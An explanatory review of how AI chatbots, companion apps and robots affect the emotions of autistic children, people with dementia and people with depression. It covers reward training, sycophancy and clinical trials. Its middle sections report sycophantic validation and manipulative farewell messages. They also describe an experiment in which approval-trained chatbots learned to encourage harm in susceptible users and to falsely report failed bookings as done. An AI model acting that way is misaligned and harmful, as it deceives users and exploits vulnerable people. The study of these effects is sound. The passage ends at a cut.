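# Emotional effects of AI-generated content on autistic children, people with dementia and people with depression

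## The three groups, the systems they use and what emotional influence means

Chatbots, companion apps, social robots and AI-generated media can change how a person feels. Emotional influence is any change in mood, distress, attachment or emotional habits that a system's output causes, intended or not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes deliberate manipulation from unintended harms such as dependence. It also reports that hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day. Companies mostly design these systems for adults without developmental conditions such as autism, and mostly test them on the same people. Autistic people (especially children), people with dementia and people with depression also use them and may respond differently.

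If a user tells a chatbot that they can't face seeing anyone this week, it may reply that this makes complete sense, that they deserve the rest, and that it is always here for them. A busy adult outside these three groups will probably read the reply as a pleasantry and cancel dinner. An autistic child may take "always here" as a literal promise and be upset when the app is down. A person with dementia may forget that a machine wrote the message and go looking for the friend they think sent it. For a person in a depressive episode, withdrawing from others is often part of the illness, and the reply endorses that withdrawal. These reactions aren't certain. Many autistic children would find the message unremarkable, and some depressed people would be glad of a kind sentence. But the wording is the same in all four cases, so testing the wording alone cannot reveal these differences.

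### The three groups

Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication, restricted or repetitive behaviour, and unusual sensory processing. It affects almost 1 in 31 children, according to the review *Depression in autism spectrum disorder*. Some autistic children speak fluently, others hardly speak, and some also have an intellectual disability, so a result from articulate twelve-year-olds may not apply to a child who does not speak.

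Major depression combines persistent low mood with anhedonia (loss of interest or pleasure), feelings of worthlessness, and cognitive and physical symptoms. Its severity varies widely. Chatbot studies recruit both people who meet the criteria for a diagnosis and people who don't but score as mildly depressed on a questionnaire.

Dementia is a progressive decline in memory, language and planning that interferes with independent life. About 57 million people had it in 2021, according to a World Health Organization figure cited in *Psychometric Properties of the Greek Apathy Evaluation Scale Clinician Version*. The stage matters as much as the diagnosis. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause. Apathy, depression, anxiety and agitation appear early in the disease, while hallucinations and delusions generally come later, as *The neural basis of neuropsychiatric symptoms in Alzheimer’s disease*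 describes. Many studies also enrol people with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that leaves everyday independence largely intact. They can usually explain what a chatbot is, while someone with advanced dementia may not be able to.

The groups overlap. *Processes Associated with the Development of Depression in Autistic Individuals* estimates that about 23% of autistic people currently have depression and 37% have it at some point in their lives, compared with 3.8% of the world population in 2019. The rates vary considerably with age. *Depression in autism spectrum disorder* applies the 37% figure to adults and gives 14.4% for autistic people overall, while *Longitudinal Analyses of Mental Health in Autistic Individuals* reports 1% for autistic children and 12.7% for adolescents. All the estimates for autistic people are uncertain because autism and depression have similar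 symptoms and researchers have validated only a few depression scales for autistic people.

Depression is common in dementia too, and often occurs alongside apathy. Estimates of how common apathy is vary widely. *Prevalence of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia in Community-Dwelling Dementia Patients* (Kwon and Lee, 2021) pooled thirty studies of people living at home and found apathy in 32%. A longitudinal study cited in the Greek research found it in about 74% of people with mild dementia, but that figure includes anyone who was apathetic at any point during the study. Apathy complicates research on emotion because a resident who sits quietly beside a robot may be content, depressed or apathetic, and an observer can easily mistake one for another.

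### The systems, and whom they are for

The makers of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini market them as help with any task. They did not build them for any of the three groups, but people in these groups use them. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) cites survey work suggesting that emotional support and companionship may now be the leading use of these chatbots. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by self-identified autistic users and found people using ChatGPT to organise tasks and regulate their emotions.

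Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, act as a friend, partner or fictional person. They are for the general public, including lonely people. What separates them from general-purpose chatbots depends partly on how people use them. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* defines companionship as repeated use for emotional presence or social support, and people can use ChatGPT this way too.

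Therapy chatbots are aimed at people with depression, among others. Older ones are rule-based and select each reply from a set written by people, which a clinician can read before release. Generative ones compose each reply afresh, so nobody can check them all beforehand. Chatbots marketed for therapy have not always been tested in trials. Bockting and colleagues give the example of Ash, which Slingshot AI launched as an AI designed for therapy after a beta test with 50,000 users, but without a randomised trial of its benefits or harms.

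Socially assistive robots help people through social interaction instead of physical work, and developers often design them for people with dementia or autistic children. PARO, a furry robotic seal, responds to touch but doesn't hold conversations. *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners* describes other robots for people with dementia that give reminders, find lost objects or help a person record feelings to share with their family. By contrast, manufacturers sell toys with built-in chatbots to children in general, including autistic children.

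Studies in this field use the word "AI" for very different systems. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed forty studies. Twenty-four used robots, twelve used text chatbots (mainly for caregivers), three combined several modes, and one used a telephone voice service. Only eight of the forty used large language models or other generative AI. Most of what researchers know about conversational systems and dementia therefore concerns scripted systems, and those results are not findings about ChatGPT.

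The last systems on the list generate images, video, music and voices. People in the three groups encounter most of this content by accident. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) considers a person who searches for material about depression during an episode and finds AI-generated video, which might normalise the experience, stigmatise it, or offer a model of recovery or of self-harm. But some generated voices and faces are intended for these groups. Caregivers in *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults* described robots for people with cognitive impairment that can simulate a familiar voice or face.

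### How training on human ratings works

A chatbot starts as a base model, a network that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that follows. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score reflects several things, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

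Part of that score usually comes from human comparisons. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number *r* that accounts for those choices. In the standard version, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so equal scores mean an even split and a bigger gap means a more lopsided one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what follows when training pushes a chatbot towards high scores. In the idealised case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes.

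A small bias can grow quickly under this rule. Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose the agreeable reply over the corrective one 60% of the time, and the base model produces each half the time. The trained model then gives the agreeable reply 60% of the time with β at 1 and 88% of the time with β at 5. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with false beliefs rises only where agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-scoring replies, and there is little to amplify if the base model almost never agrees with a falsehood. In their experiments, however, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration. The reward depends only on the prompt and the reply, so a reader's age or diagnosis can affect it only if the conversation reveals that information.

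This result is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Shapira and colleagues define it narrowly as agreement with a false belief. The broader definition in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for emotional effects. Their "social sycophancy" means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, which a chatbot can do even while contradicting the user. For example, it may tell someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. People in their experiments rated sycophantic replies about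 9% higher in quality, a kind of preference that models learn from training on ratings.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. A small group of users had liked it in testing, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

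### Attachment, reliance and the outcomes that studies measure

Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to a machine. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, which is the names, voices and first-person language that developers add to encourage it. Anthropomorphism happens in the user's mind, and may occur even when the user knows the other party is a computer. They describe early tests of GPT-4o's voice mode in which some users said things to it like "This is our last day together."

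Emotional reliance is dependence on a system for comfort or company that displaces other support or is hard to give up. Heavy use alone does not establish it. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people who use a system the same amount can enjoy it casually, get some extra reassurance from it, or make it central to managing their emotions. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Reliance can stay hidden until the system changes. When Replika's maker altered or removed some features, users reported grief and betrayal, according to Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) in *Feeling Machines*.

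Studies often combine four outcomes that should be measured separately. Momentary mood is how someone feels during or just after a conversation. Clinical symptoms, such as weeks of low mood and poor sleep, change more slowly. Attachment is a person's bond with the system, which they do not always recognise as emotional. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 21 of the 45 participants whose attachment scores rose denied having become emotionally attached. The fourth outcome is the effect on human relationships. One hypothesis, compensation, is that a chatbot supplies support that a person lacks. The competing hypothesis, displacement, is that it replaces contact the person would otherwise have had.

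These outcomes can move in opposite directions, so a study that measures only one can miss effects on the others. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which users' mental health improved while their offline relationships suffered. The MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users that measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use separately. One analysis in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) linked an engaging voice to lower emotional dependence and less problematic use, but found no detectable difference in loneliness or socialising.

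The scales below recur in the research.

| Scale | What it measures | Who supplies the answers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depressive symptoms over the past two weeks | The person | 0–27; higher is worse |
| Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS) | Depression in older people | The person, with yes or no | 0–15 or 0–30; higher is worse |
| Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia | Depression in people with dementia | A clinician, after interviewing carer and patient | 0–38; higher is worse |
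| Neuropsychiatric Inventory (NPI) | Agitation, apathy, delusions and similar symptoms | A carer | 0–144 in the twelve-item version; higher is worse |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | The person | 20–80 in the twenty-item version; higher is lonelier |
| Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) | Memory, orientation and language | The person, in a short test | 0–30; higher is better |

The PHQ-9 has nine items, each scored from 0 to 3 according to how often the symptom occurs, and clinicians commonly treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of probable depression. Chan and colleagues list it among measures of caregivers' mental health, so a dementia study that reports less depression may have measured it in caregivers rather than patients. They also found that studies rarely used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, although developers often present companionship as the purpose of these systems.

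### Unwanted effects, unpredictable effects and vulnerable users

An unwanted effect is one that the user, the family, a clinician or the company would prefer to avoid. An unpredictable effect is one that nobody could have foreseen from what they knew. OpenAI's April 2025 update had effects the company did not want, but their general direction was foreseeable. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it. Other effects are deliberate but unwelcome to the user. Freire and colleagues cite an audit of companion apps that found manipulative farewell messages, meant to keep people talking after they had said they wanted to leave. Unexpected effects can also be welcome. In the interview study, one caregiver's father wandered daily in search of his dead wife until a robot's programmed videos distracted him and he stopped leaving home.

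Developers can test for foreseeable harms before release, but someone has to watch how a particular person is doing to notice the unforeseeable ones. It is also not always clear what counts as unwanted. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

"Vulnerable" is a disputed label for the people in these groups. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy affected participants largely regardless of their personal traits, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. Some users also object that the word invites other people to make decisions for them. The label is easier to defend when it describes a person in a particular situation who is more likely than the assumed user to be harmed by a given interaction. For example, an autistic adult may be a vulnerable user of a companion app in the month after a bereavement but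 not a year later.

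## Why a system built for the typical adult may affect these users differently

### Optimising for the average

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and can either validate or gently challenge what they say when they describe a bad week. In this made-up example, validation raises the well-being of 95 users by 1 unit but lowers that of the other five by 4, because it confirms a belief that is making them worse. A gentle challenge is less pleasant but raises everyone's well-being by 0.5. Validation has the higher average, 0.75 units compared with 0.5. A product can therefore do well on average while harming the same few people every time.

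| What the chatbot does | Each of the 95 | Each of the 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates everyone | +1 | −4 | 0.75 |
| Challenges everyone | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives each group its better reply | +1 | +0.5 | 0.975 |

A company that must give everyone the same reply and wants the highest average will choose validation. It would change that choice only if the harmed group grew beyond 10% of users, or if each of the five lost more than 9. Giving each group the reply that works better for it beats both policies, but the company would have to know which group each user belongs to.

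Actual training is cruder because it uses people's choices between replies instead of measuring their well-being. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways not recorded in the reward model's data ("hidden context"), the standard method ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. With two replies, this amounts to a majority vote. Suppose 100 people each vote for the reply that is better for them, and a validating reply is better for 95 of them. It wins whether it harms the other five slightly or severely.

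Training then widens the majority's lead. Under the formulas given earlier, a 95% preference produces a reward gap of about 2.9. A chatbot that initially gave each reply half the time would, after training, give the validating reply 95% of the time with β at 1 and 99.7% with β at 2. With β at 2, the five users who wanted the challenging reply would get it about three times in a thousand. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses the term "minority erasure" for cases like this, where rare but important preferences disappear into the average.

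So far the five have voted against the reply that harms them. If they like it too, all 100 choose validation and the ratings contain no sign of a problem. Some evidence suggests that people do like replies that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the rest. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the study mostly measured the potential for harm because the researchers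 could rarely see what users did next.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. If one user in 300 were at risk in the example above, the average would favour the challenging reply only if that user lost more than 149. Tests of new releases can also miss harm to a small group. When OpenAI tries out a version of ChatGPT on a small number of users, it looks at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between paired replies and usage patterns. After the April 2025 update, it acknowledged that these trials had lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

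### Training on approval when a few users are susceptible

A chatbot that remembers past conversations has some of the information it would need to treat users differently. But training will teach it to use that information to protect these users only if doing so raises the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the reward is the user's approval.

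The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,200 opening situations for each topic. In most settings, a copy of the Llama model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the cycle with the new version.

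In the first of four settings, therapy, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or social isolation and wanted encouragement to carry on. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight or a restaurant table, for example, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as neglecting their medication. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. In the political setting, users' questions revealed their opinions.

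When every simulated user rewarded the wrong behaviour, the chatbot began giving harmful replies within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users' problem habits, told them that failed bookings had gone through, left out the downsides of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

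Few real people would reward advice like that, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mix of users. Most were independent and rated sound advice higher, while a minority were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and rated encouragement higher. Each conversation began with notes on the user's history and character, which stood in for a chatbot's memory. Even when the susceptible users made up only 2% of the population, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in them and behaved normally with the rest.

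The chatbot could pick up the harmful pattern even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. Follow-up experiments used equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In some, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others, and the chatbot picked up the pattern faster than it had with the gullibility notes. In another version, the openings were identical, so only the conversation itself could reveal which users were susceptible. The chatbot then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. A person might therefore be at risk without disclosing a diagnosis, if the way they write is associated with approving of harmful replies. Some users who would have preferred honest advice also received harmful replies.

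Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First they mixed ordinary safety-training data into each round, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. Then they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. They gave the vetoing model a general instruction, a written constitution or a five-point harm scale, and in a fourth version they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, they removed much of the plainly harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking.

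Standard tests would probably have missed the problem. Training often barely changed the chatbot's scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harm in the therapy setting continued. Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't help much either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

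It's hard to say how far this applies to ChatGPT or Replika. Language models supplied all the ratings, and the researchers concede that some of the settings were unrealistic. None was about autism, dementia or depression, although social isolation comes close to the last. With paid raters, a model usually has no information about the individual, so training can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. The experiment best supports the claim that training on approval can lead a model to harm a susceptible minority selectively when something identifies its members. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o combined a thumbs-up signal with changes to memory, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

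### How a belief can grow over a conversation

Unlike the simulated users in those experiments, whose characters were fixed, real users change as they talk. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this change can become a feedback loop. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

In this account, a user first expresses a belief, for example that colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot bases its reply on the conversation so far and tends to agree, so it affirms the belief in fluent, confident language. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and restates the belief more firmly, and the chatbot then bases its next reply partly on that statement. The user can come to believe in the same way that the chatbot is a friend who understands, which makes them less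 likely to doubt the first belief. If the user sees fewer people as a result, others have fewer chances to disagree.

A chatbot's ordinary kindness can be enough to sustain a false belief. *Position* (2026) argues that models trained to affirm users fail to separate emotional support from endorsement of users' beliefs. It describes reports of delusional conversations in which users said they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation without suggesting a mundane explanation. Making a model warmer can make this worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tuning for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief.

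The same chatbot could hardly affect one user and seriously affect another, because a moderate difference between people can become a large one over a long conversation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user begins with a conviction of strength 1. Each reply echoes 80% of the conviction the user last expressed, and the user adds half of that echo to the original conviction. After enough turns, the conviction settles at about 1.7. If the user adds 90% of the echo instead, it settles at about 3.6. In general, it settles at 1 / (1 − *eu*), where *e* is the share the chatbot echoes and *u* is the share the user takes up.

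Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user and the other a chatbot. The simulated users had varying degrees of paranoia and talked for ten turns about a worrying event at work. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because no person took part, the results are evidence only about the chatbot's half of the loop. Some of the chatbot's paranoia also came from its instructions.

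There is less evidence from people. Dohnány and colleagues cite one experiment in which users' mood followed the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies. Another experiment, on general knowledge questions, found that people changed their minds more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and that believing it was conscious mattered less. That result is a reason not to give friendship too large a role. The psychiatrists among Dohnány and colleagues have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania, but the group calls many aspects of its proposal speculative and doesn't know how common the loop is. Other researchers have used simulated users to look for vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which replies that would ordinarily be supportive repeatedly strengthen the process behind a person's difficulty.

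### A chain of mechanisms for each group

The loop describes users in general, but each group has its own reasons for being more or less affected. The table breaks these reasons into links. A link is marked "tested" if an experiment or measurement supports it under the conditions given, and "conjectured" if it rests mainly on argument.

| Group | Link | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | The person tells the chatbot about negative beliefs and plans to withdraw | Recognised features of the illness |
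| | The chatbot affirms them | Tested on general requests for advice |
| | Affirmation strengthens the beliefs and prolongs rumination | Conjectured |
| | Relief is brief, so the person returns for more reassurance | Conjectured |
| Autism | A chatbot is more predictable and less tiring to the senses than people are | Conjectured; depends on the system |
| | The person reads friendly wording literally, or attributes a mind to the chatbot | Conjectured; tentative evidence on autistic traits |
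| | The chatbot replaces more difficult human contact | Conjectured; tentative evidence on autistic traits |
| | Emotion-recognition software misreads the person and responds wrongly | Conjectured |
| Dementia | The person is less able to check who is speaking and what is true | Conjectured for chatbots |
| | An experience produces a feeling | Tested with films and music |
| | The feeling outlasts the memory of its cause | Tested with films and music |
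| | The person and the carer can't explain the distress | Conjectured |

**Depression.** Cognitive therapists think that beliefs such as "I'm a burden" help sustain depression, partly because people who hold them avoid situations that might disprove them. A sycophantic chatbot might confirm such a belief by agreeing with the user, or contradict it by flattering them. The danger is clearer when the user proposes to withdraw from other people, because Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did.

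Rumination means going over the same distress repeatedly without moving towards doing anything about it. A chatbot can prolong this for hours by giving a new sympathetic reply each time. In reassurance seeking, a person asks whether anyone still cares about them, feels better for a while, then doubts the answer and asks again. Friends eventually get tired of this, which can damage the friendship. Asking a chatbot, which doesn't get tired, may spare the friendship, but it also removes one of the things that would interrupt the cycle. Psychologists know both habits well from relationships between people, but their extension to chatbots is conjecture.

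Noticing a chatbot's flattery may not protect users much. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who called the flattery manipulative and then added, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

**Autism.** Companion chatbots often say things that some autistic people might take literally, such as "I missed you," which describes nothing that happened. It is uncertain whether autistic users are more likely to believe there is a mind behind such words. Many autistic people have difficulty inferring what others leave unsaid, which might make them less inclined to read feelings into a chatbot. But Dohnány and colleagues cite work suggesting the opposite, and say that people with autistic traits might be more prone to anthropomorphism and more likely to replace difficult human interactions with chatbots. Surveys of autistic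 traits and attachment are also relevant, but traits in the general population are not equivalent to a diagnosis.

Predictability and sensory load depend on the product. A text app can be silent and let users take as long as they like to answer. A robot with motors, lights and a synthetic voice may be harder to tolerate than a quiet person. Replika users grieved when the company altered its features, and a sudden change like that could be more upsetting for users who like predictability.

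Software that recognises emotions from faces and voices works best on people whose expressions resemble those it learned from. If it was trained on non-autistic people, it may mistake an autistic person's still face for boredom or miss distress altogether. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, describe a proposed system for autistic children that would monitor speech, facial expression, movement and brain activity. It would look for signs such as repetitive behaviour or agitation, then give the child cues or change the task. Some autistic people use repetitive movement to calm themselves, so a system that treated it as a problem could interrupt a child who was coping well. Al-Refai and colleagues raise a different concern, that children could come to depend on the cues unless the system gradually withdraws them.

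Sycophancy could also matter in autism support. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on clinical dialogue about autism intervention, warns that a model may reinforce inappropriate thinking. It also cites evidence that sycophancy builds up over several turns, but that evidence is about language models in general.

**Dementia.** Hoey and MacKinnon (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, distinguish factual reasoning (who this is, what they just said) from a sense of how a person or situation feels. In their theory, which is a computational model, people rely more on this feeling when the facts are uncertain. They argue that dementia weakens factual reasoning while emotional and social reasoning stays relatively intact, so a mother may not recognise her son but will remember how being with him should feel. If the theory also applies to chatbots, one with a warm, familiar manner might feel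 like family to someone who can't work out what it is.

There is much better evidence for the next part of the chain, that an emotion can outlast the memory of what caused it. In *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) showed sad and happy film clips to 17 people with probable Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. Participants rated their emotions before each set of clips and three times afterwards, and took a memory test shortly after watching. The patients remembered far less than the healthy group, but they went on feeling sad or happy well after they had forgotten the films. Their sadness stayed above its starting level for more than 30 minutes, even in patients with no conscious memory of the films, and it lasted longer in those who remembered less. According to the university press release, published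 by Neuroscience News as *Alzheimer's Patients Can Still Feel the Emotion*, four patients couldn't recall a single fact about the films and one didn't remember watching any.

Two other studies found similar effects. In an earlier study of people with amnesia, happiness lasted about as long as it did in other people, but sadness lasted longer, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. In *Hooked on a Feeling*, Reschke-Hernandez, Belfi and colleagues (2020) played 20 people with Alzheimer's and 19 healthy people music they had chosen. Four and a half minutes of sad or happy music produced feelings that lasted up to 20 minutes, although the people with Alzheimer's had trouble remembering the music.

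The samples were small, and the researchers tracked feelings for only minutes. None of the three studies used a chatbot, but the effect does not seem specific to film, and a distressing conversation might well cause it too. If so, a carer might find someone in tears half an hour later who cannot say why, and the chat log could be the only record of the cause. Repeated upsets might have a longer-lasting effect, though the film and music studies did not test that.

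### Why the same systems might suit these users better

In all of these chains, the comparison is between a chatbot and good human company, which many people in the three groups don't have. It would be fairer to compare the chatbot with the company they actually get.

A woman with dementia asks her husband for the twentieth time that morning when lunch is, and he snaps at her. She forgets the exchange but, judging by the film studies, may stay upset for some time. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* describes evidence that people with Alzheimer's are also more likely than others to take on the emotions of those around them, and that negative emotions picked up this way can show up as behavioural symptoms. A voice assistant would answer the twentieth question in the same tone as the first. The finding that feelings can outlast memories is therefore as much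 a reason to use these systems as a reason to avoid them. *Happiness, positive emotions, and subjective well-being in dementia* argues that people with moderate or severe dementia can still experience happiness, so a pleasant conversation may be worth having even if the person forgets it.

Text chatbots appeal to autistic users because there is no facial expression to interpret, and users can pause for a long time or end the conversation abruptly without offending anyone. Al-Refai and colleagues use a general theory of emotion to predict that people will respond well to AI when it serves a goal they already have and they feel in control, for instance because they can stop whenever they like. They also cite a survey in which university students with conditions including autism, ADHD and dyslexia commonly used ChatGPT when they had trouble concentrating or organising their thoughts. The survey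 is evidence that these students find ChatGPT useful, but it doesn't show that using it makes them feel better.

Designing for the typical user can also deprive a minority of something that would help them. Suppose 95 users get 1 unit of benefit from chatty, varied replies and 0.9 from plain replies in a fixed format, while five autistic users get nothing from the chatty style and 3 units from the plain one. The plain style has the higher average benefit, 1.005 against 0.95, and each user in the majority loses only 0.1 under it. If the users voted, however, the chatty style would win by 95 to 5. A designer who worries only about protecting vulnerable users from the standard product could overlook this loss.

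The benefit depends on the system being predictable, so the argument fits a scripted reminder service or a robot such as PARO better than a generative chatbot. A generative chatbot may word the same answer differently each time, and Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots reverse their position too readily when a user objects.

People with depression may find it easier to confide in a chatbot, which won't judge them, especially if they already think they are a burden. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge reports of greater happiness, useful non-judgemental insights and fewer suicidal thoughts among chatbot users. But they also argue that socially anxious people may come to prefer a companion that can't reject them and has no needs of its own, and so miss chances to learn that other people are kinder than they feared. The overall effect probably depends on whether the person would otherwise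 have told nobody or talked to someone who knows them and might disagree, such as a sister.

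## Trials of chatbots with depressed and lonely adults

Randomised trials assign people to a chatbot or a comparison group by chance, so the groups should start out much alike, and a difference between them at the end probably comes from the chatbot. The chatbot's apparent benefit also depends on what the comparison group received. In the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, the comparison group was on a waiting list.

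### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot to treat people with clinical symptoms. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 got the app and 104 waited for it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the participants as diagnosed, but the registry entry, Veeva's *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, lists questionnaires as the basis for entry, with the PHQ-9 for depression. It also excludes people under treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

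The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Nearly all of them tried it, and they spent an average of about six hours on it in the first four weeks. Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, according to Dartmouth. A fall of that size would lower a PHQ-9 score of 16 to about 8.

The 51% improvement is measured against participants' own earlier scores, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. People tend to answer advertisements like this one when they feel bad, and some will feel better a month later whatever they do. If the waiting group had improved by a hypothetical 20%, only the other 31 percentage points could be due to Therabot. The comparison with the waiting list is better evidence. Heinz and colleagues found significantly larger improvements with Therabot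 than in the waiting group at both four and eight weeks. However, participants knew whether they had the app, and that alone may have affected the result.

Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. This bond may be part of how the treatment works. The ratings don't measure whether users would have had trouble giving up the app.

Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Users sent more than 25,000 messages, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000, not counting any bad ones they missed. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot. Digital Health Insights reports that the researchers think such tools are far from ready for unsupervised use.

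### ChatGPT against a therapy chatbot

Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one without supervision. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 44 adults to ChatMind, a generative chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy and steers each session towards a small practical step. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbot groups were supposed to complete nine sessions in three weeks.

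PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with questionnaires alone, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. These are effects of 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores vary between people). The 95% intervals run from 0.11 to 0.84 and from 0.06 to 0.82, so the true benefit could be substantial or close to zero. Both average differences are below 3.3 points, a common threshold for a change patients would notice. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression scale, which covers how much symptoms interfere with daily life.

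The two chatbots differed by only 0.2 points on the PHQ-9. But the interval around that difference stretches more than two points in each direction, so the trial can't establish that they work equally well. Some other features call for caution too:

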